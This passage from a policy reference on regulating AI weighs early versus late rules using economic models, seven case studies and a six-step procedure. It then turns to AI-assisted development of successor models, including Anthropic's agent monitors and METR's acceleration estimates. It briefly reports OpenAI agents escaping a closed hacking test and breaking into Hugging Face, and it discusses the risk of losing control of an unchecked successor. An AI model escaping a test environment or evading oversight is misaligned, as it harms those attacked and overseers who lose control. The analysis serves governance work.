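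Finally, the research may give the wrong answer or arrive too late. In the first example, if a test never raises a false alarm but misses 20% of real risks, the expected loss from doing research first rises from 1.15 to 1.65. If the test misses more than about a third of real risks, the loss exceeds the 2.0 for acting early. If the study takes so long that the rule averts only 60% of the harm, the loss is 2.15, which is also worse than acting early. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices, for example, was too small and too slow.

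### Learning and irreversible harm

Economists have studied how the chance of learning more should affect an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural land. A developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can restore a valley once a dam has flooded it. Waiting therefore has an extra benefit, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

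Publishing a model's weights is a similar commitment. In an invented example, publication brings benefits worth 10 and has a 20% chance of causing harm worth 40. The expected gain is 10 − 8 = 2, so a company that had to decide immediately would publish. If waiting a year would reduce the benefits by 1 but reveal whether the model is harmful, the company would publish only if it is harmless, for an expected gain of 80% of 9, or 7.2.

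This result supports delaying the technology's release, which may require the government to act early. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may also be irreversible, for instance if companies buy equipment that they can't use for anything else. In that case, Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delaying the rule. Whether to delay the release or the rule depends on which would be harder to undo.

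*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back and the size of the damage.

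Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If a disaster would arrive at a rate λ, the odds that one is coming are multiplied by e^(−λt) after t years without one. With a starting probability of 20% and a rate of 0.1 a year, the probability falls to about 8% after 10 years and 3% after 20. It is therefore best to adopt AI slowly at first and faster later.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, when potential damage is large, faster technological growth eventually makes slower adoption better. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. When benefits grow quickly, most of them lie in the future, so a short delay loses little. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt too fast. A government could tax each sector based on its potential harm or, if it can't set separate taxes, keep the technology out of the most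 dangerous sectors until the risk looks low.

These conclusions depend on where the information comes from. Arrow and Fisher assumed that it arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". Acemoglu and Lensman assume it too, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In the published-model example, if harm showed up only after publication, the company would learn nothing by waiting a year, and its expected gain would fall from 2 to 1.

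Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a model on the opposite assumption. There are two periods, and harm becomes visible only through use. The more people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely a regulator is to discover any harm before the second. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it also causes damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25%. If the regulator can learn from the first period and withdraw the technology, it is worthwhile up to:

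(1 + 0.9) × 1 / (4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 39%

A regulator could therefore accept an expected loss at first to find out whether AI is safe. If nobody can reverse adoption, the result changes. Full adoption at once is then best only if the chance of harm is below about 15%. At 20% the best first step is to adopt to about 69% of the full extent. (These figures come from the payoffs in the model, because two formulas in the January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips.)

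*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, claims that there is "no reason to delay" when harms appear only in real use. That is too strong, since Gans's own irreversible case still gives a reason for caution.

Real regulators may also need much less adoption to discover harm than they would in Gans's model, where the chance of discovery equals the share of full adoption, so a 95% chance requires 95% adoption. If a product harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 users has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. For a harm that affects one user in a million, the trial would need about 3 million people. A staged release can therefore reveal common harms at little risk, but rare ones may appear only after the product is widespread. In either case, investigators would still have to work out whether the product caused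 the harm.

All these models also assume that somebody will notice harm when it happens. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. A year without reports is much weaker evidence if companies hold the records and don't have to share them, as was the case with companion chatbots. Wide adoption then exposes people to harm without teaching the regulator much, so Gans's argument works only if companies have to report harm.

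Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a sandbox trial, and then use the results to release or withdraw it. They argue that a tax on expected harm would not be enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them believes. In the cost model, a sandbox trial is close to obtaining timely evidence, provided that the trial is safe. OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 was supposed to be a closed experiment but ended in a real break-in, so some systems need rules for sandbox testing before they need rules for release.

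## Comparing the cases, and a procedure for new ones

The table compares the seven cases as they stood in late 2026. At stage 1 no system has the capability the harm requires, and at stage 4 somebody has documented harm. For the EU AI Act and the American bills, the stages describe the risks legislators had in mind. Election and sexual deepfakes have separate rows because their histories differ so much.

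| Case | Stage when rules were proposed | Stage in late 2026 | Kind of miss | Who held the best evidence | Could late action still help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company agents | Few dedicated rules so far | At least 3 | Capability without a rule | Companies that run them | Usually, because most errors are small |
| Companion chatbots | 4 on families' accounts (2025) | 4 on families' accounts | Capability without a rule | Developers | Only for other users |
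| Election deepfakes | 3 (2019) | 4, if deceiving voters is itself a harm | Some laws restricted too much speech and missed chatbots | Partly public | Rarely, once people have voted |
| Sexual deepfakes | 4 (2019) | 4 | Capability without a rule for years | Victims and platforms | Partly, because copies survive removal |
| Biological weapons | 1 (2023) | Uncertain, from 1 to 3 | None established | Developers | No |
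| Hacking agents | 1 (2024) | 4 | Capability without a rule, mainly in internal use | Developers | Often, because companies can repair systems |
| EU AI Act | At least 3 for recruitment (2021), 1 for loss of control (2023) | 4 for recruitment, 1 or 4 for loss of control, depending on the definition | Both kinds | Developers | Depends on the risk |
| US frontier bills | 1 for catastrophes (2024) | No catastrophe so far, but smaller hacking harms are at 4 | SB 53 defines incidents narrowly | Developers | Not after a catastrophe |

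In these cases, legislators more often left an existing capability unregulated than regulated one that no system had. But the table probably understates how often legislators regulate imagined systems, because all its cases made news, and systems that are never built lead to few lawsuits or headlines.

Older technologies provide some of the missing examples. *The governance misspecification problem*, a legal article about rules that depend on poor proxies, describes the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes and designed a detailed royalty scheme for them. The Act's definition of a digital recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Few households bought the recorders. Within six years a court held that the Act didn't cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, so a single definition had produced both kinds of miss.

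In every case except deepfakes, the companies that built or ran the systems held the best evidence. Researchers could count some deepfakes because many circulate in public. Reporting duties would therefore have added the most in the other cases, but only if companies recognised what they were seeing, which OpenAI failed to do in May 2026.

The cases differ most in whether anyone could repair the harm. They also differ in how quickly somebody acted, and the stage of the risk doesn't explain the difference in speed. Sexual deepfakes were at stage 4 for years before Congress made publishing them a crime, while Anthropic adopted its first biological safeguards policy when the risk was at stage 1. Companies could often act within weeks once they accepted they had a problem. A rule that makes a company look for problems may therefore achieve more than one that prescribes a particular safeguard.

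### A procedure in six steps

The following procedure is original to this reference. A legislator or company can use it to decide whether a new AI risk needs a rule, and which kind.

1. Name the system and the harm. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, who argue that a rule works better the more precisely its drafters identify the harm and whoever is best placed to prevent it. The Take It Down Act supports this step because it defines one injury, the publication of intimate images without consent. Companion chatbots strain it, since several families sued over ChatGPT, which its maker could call a general assistant. Drafters should describe what a system can do, whatever its maker calls it.

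2. List the system's capabilities and access, including internal use, as in the inventory for company agents. The attack on Hugging Face supports counting internal use, because most of it came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Open-weight image models strain the step because nobody knows who runs them or with what changes. For these, a legislator has to assume the widest plausible access.

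3. Find the stage and date the evidence. Hacking, which moved from stage 1 to stage 4 in little more than a year, supports this step. Biological weapons strain it, because tests can't settle their stage. An honest answer in such a case is a range, and the rule has to make sense across all of it.

4. Estimate the lead time and whether anyone could reverse the harm. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, writes about robots, but his way of measuring delay applies more widely. He separates the time until an effect becomes visible from the time until an institution responds, and he doesn't count public statements as a response. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May 2026. Outsiders learned of the break-in 51 days later, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests about the escapes roughly three months after that. Biological weapons support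 this step, since no late response could undo an epidemic. The EU AI Act strains it, because legislators misjudged their own lead time and had to postpone the rules on high-risk uses by 16 months.

5. Choose the lightest rule that fits. From lightest to heaviest, the usual options are existing law, a process rule, a conditional rule (agreed safeguards that fall due at a trigger) and a substantive rule. The Biden robocall supports starting with existing law, which was enough for regulators to fine the man responsible. Companion chatbots strain this advice, since families could sue under existing law but courts have still decided little.

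6. Set a trigger and a review date. Anthropic had its stricter biological safeguards ready in May 2025 because it had fixed a threshold in advance. Its later rewording of another threshold, two weeks before it judged a model against it, strains the step. Somebody other than the company should control the wording of a trigger that carries legal duties.

For the fifth step, the next table offers a default. Drafters can depart from it if they can explain why.

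| Stage | People can repair the harm | Nobody can repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing law, plus money for tests | Process rule, plus a conditional rule if the capability could arrive within the lead time |
| 2 | Process rule | Conditional rule that controls access |
| 3 | Existing law, plus a process rule if companies hold the records | Narrow substantive rule |
| 4 | Substantive rule where existing law has failed | Substantive rule |

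A substantive rule can be too broad even at stage 4. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii as well as California because the laws could discourage protected speech such as parody.

The procedure fits the seven cases partly because its steps came from them, so the fit is weak evidence that it works. It could also have failed in a real decision in August 2024, when hacking by AI agents was at stage 1. The UK AI Security Institute didn't publish its first estimate of the trend until November 2025. An official who pictured a defaced website as the likely harm would have recommended only tests, while one who pictured a hospital losing its records would have recommended a process rule. The second official would have been better prepared for 2026, but not because of better evidence. The table can't settle what harm to expect, but officials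 who use it have to state their assumption.

### Review clauses, expiry dates and sandboxes

American agencies often treat mandatory reviews as a formality, according to *The governance misspecification problem*, although such reviews often work well in other countries. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, and the OECD both still recommend them.

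Frequently updating a limit isn't enough if the measure itself has stopped working. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then in three steps during 2000 to 85,000 million, about 436 times the original. By the late 1990s buyers could get around any limit by linking cheap computers together, but the government kept using theoretical operations per second as its measure until 2006.

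A review should therefore start with the rule's purpose, which is easier if the legislature has written it into the law. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations needs such a review because reasoning models and more efficient training have already weakened it.

An agency can also update a rule quickly when it has the power and the will. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded by selling slightly modified chips there. A year later the department extended the restrictions to those chips and waived the usual 30-day wait, but Nvidia had been able to sell them in the meantime.

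An expiry date goes further than a review clause because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. Utah's 2024 AI law was due to expire in May 2025, so legislators at least had to return to the subject before extending it to July 2027. But a renewal vote doesn't guarantee a careful review. The USA PATRIOT Act put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in 2001, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

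A useful law can also expire by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks. Although nobody had shown that the law no longer worked, it lapsed at the end of September 2025 when Congress failed to renew it during a budget dispute. Congress revived it temporarily in November.

Legislators should therefore choose the default that would be easier to correct. A reporting duty should normally continue if nobody votes, because it costs relatively little and officials may never recover information that companies didn't record. An expensive restriction aimed at a speculative risk is a better candidate for automatic expiry.

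In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with some rules relaxed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential one for financial products in 2016. Economists later found that companies raised money more easily after joining, but that doesn't show the sandbox caught harmful products. The EU AI Act also provides for national sandboxes. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith avoid fines under the Act, but they remain liable for damage to others.

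A sandbox can fail in several ways. A small trial will probably miss rare harms, and a regulator that wants its sandbox to succeed may become too friendly with the participants. The system may also escape, as OpenAI's agents did from a closed test in July. If the system is good at hacking, the regulator should have someone attack the sandbox before the trial starts.

### A live question: AI that develops its successors

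Developers already use AI models to help build better ones, so this practice is a useful test of the procedure. Its usual name, "recursive self-improvement", is a poor basis for a law because it is ambiguous. METR (2026) explains that some people use it for any feedback from a model's abilities into later models, while others reserve it for development without human involvement. A law that used the first meaning would cover every major developer, while one that used the second would cover none.

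Naming two separate harms is clearer. In the first, AI help makes capabilities grow too fast for tests, safeguards and laws to keep up. In the second, an AI system develops a successor that nobody has properly checked, and people lose control of it. A company watching for the second can easily overlook the first. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

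#### Capability and access

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none reached AL5.

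Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate AI's role, both models may make the same mistake. The rise in the index is more informative than its level, provided that Anthropic used the same method for both months.

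The share of tasks also doesn't measure how much faster research becomes. Suppose the 26% had taken 26% of researchers' time and Claude now did it instantly. Research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), because researchers' other work would still take as long as before.

About 30,000 agents with broad access worked at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. Software checked every action before an agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people saw about 50 of them. The models behind the latest gains are unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so a rule that begins at release would not cover them.

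#### The stage, and the date of the evidence

The evidence changed considerably within three months.

| Date (2026) | Who | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| 15 September | Cunningham and colleagues | Feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration |
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
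| 9 November | Anthropic, system card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has probably not reached the company's acceleration threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic, share prospectus | The company has reached the threshold, judging by expected models |

The August finding comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It was already open to question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that Anthropic's two November statements don't contradict each other, because the system card assesses one model and the prospectus is about later ones.

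METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the pace in October 2026 was between 1.3 and 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this little weight because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

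The doubling is uncertain for other reasons too. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers.

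Outsiders can't resolve these doubts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing it would show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That is a fair reason to withhold details from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator that can keep secrets.

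Faster development is probably at stage 3, because models that speed up research already have the access they need, though nobody has documented harm from the acceleration itself. Development without people is at stage 1, since Anthropic found no research at AL5.

#### Lead time and reversibility

The lead time depends on whether the acceleration can feed itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computation to reach the same ability. Efficiency affects later improvements in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient training produces more capable AI, which then helps with research. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

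effect of past discoveries + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose the first effect is 0.6 and the product is 0.3. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises the amount of new improvement by only 0.9%, so percentage growth slows unless the company adds people or computers. If the product rises to 0.5, the total is 1.1, and each gain speeds up growth.

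Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, and they think this figure has been rising. The estimate relies partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and METR's experience suggests such reports can be far too high. Shortages of computing power or data could also weaken the feedback.

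The 9% doesn't contradict METR's doubling, because AI can make research faster without making it accelerate indefinitely, and the two results cover different data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related point with another model, in which self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and rapid progress can occur without self-amplification.

If the pace of progress has doubled, a law that takes 24 months to prepare will arrive after four years' worth of progress at the old rate. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, that becomes about two and a half to six years' worth. A company can stop using a model for research within a day, but it may be unable to regain control of a successor that has escaped, so the harm from an escape could be irreversible.

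#### The rule that fits now

Existing law covers part of this. California's SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk, but they are confidential, and the law sets no standard measure of acceleration. If an irreversible harm is at stage 1 and might arrive within the lead time, the table's default is a process rule plus a conditional rule.

The process rule would require large developers to report how much research is done by AI, how fast capabilities are improving, and how they supervise their agents. Outside evaluators and a regulator would see the unredacted evidence. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to disclose how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would show whether the feedback is getting close to sustaining itself.

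The conditional rule could be a waiting period before a new model may help develop its successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days, though he recommended 60 to 90 (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). If a developer produces a new model every 45 days and can't start on the next one without its help, a 14-day wait makes each cycle 31% longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days makes it 2.3 to 3 times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could continue with the previous model during the wait.

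Amodei also wants legislation to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, to limit recursive self-improvement, and to control the pace of development (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It would let regulators block the training or internal use of a model with unacceptable risks. Some of this goes beyond a process rule, and a law that slowed every company would also spare Anthropic the disadvantage of slowing down alone. Anthropic's interest in such a law is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but not to reject it.

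#### The trigger and the review date

Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is a poor legal trigger by itself. A company can confirm it only after months of data, and the pace might double because of more computing power or a person's clever idea. Anthropic avoided the delay by basing its judgment on the models it expected, but outsiders can't check a company's private forecast.

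OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes perplexity as another common measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. On OpenAI's test data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Developers could compare models this way if they all used the same test data. But OpenAI admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which value, and perplexity doesn't show who did the research. A statute that relied on it alone could repeat the mistake of the computer export limits.

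A better trigger would start the waiting period if outside evaluators either found that AI had completed a significant part of model development at AL5 or couldn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic already uses a similar burden of proof for biological weapons, but here the company wouldn't be judging itself. The first review should come within six months, since the share of work that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points over a six-month period. The review should cover the measures as well as the numbers.

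Two careful people could still disagree about whether the waiting period should start now. One could argue that the estimate of 9% is well below 15%, that METR's lowest result was only 1.1, and that a long wait is a serious disadvantage when leading American companies are often only months apart. She could add that faster research also helps safety work. The other could reply that safety received only about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research in a sample week in July, that the 9% is rising, and that METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident. Reading the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report might bring them closer to agreement. If they still disagreed, it would probably be because they would accept different amounts of delay to avoid an irreversible mistake.
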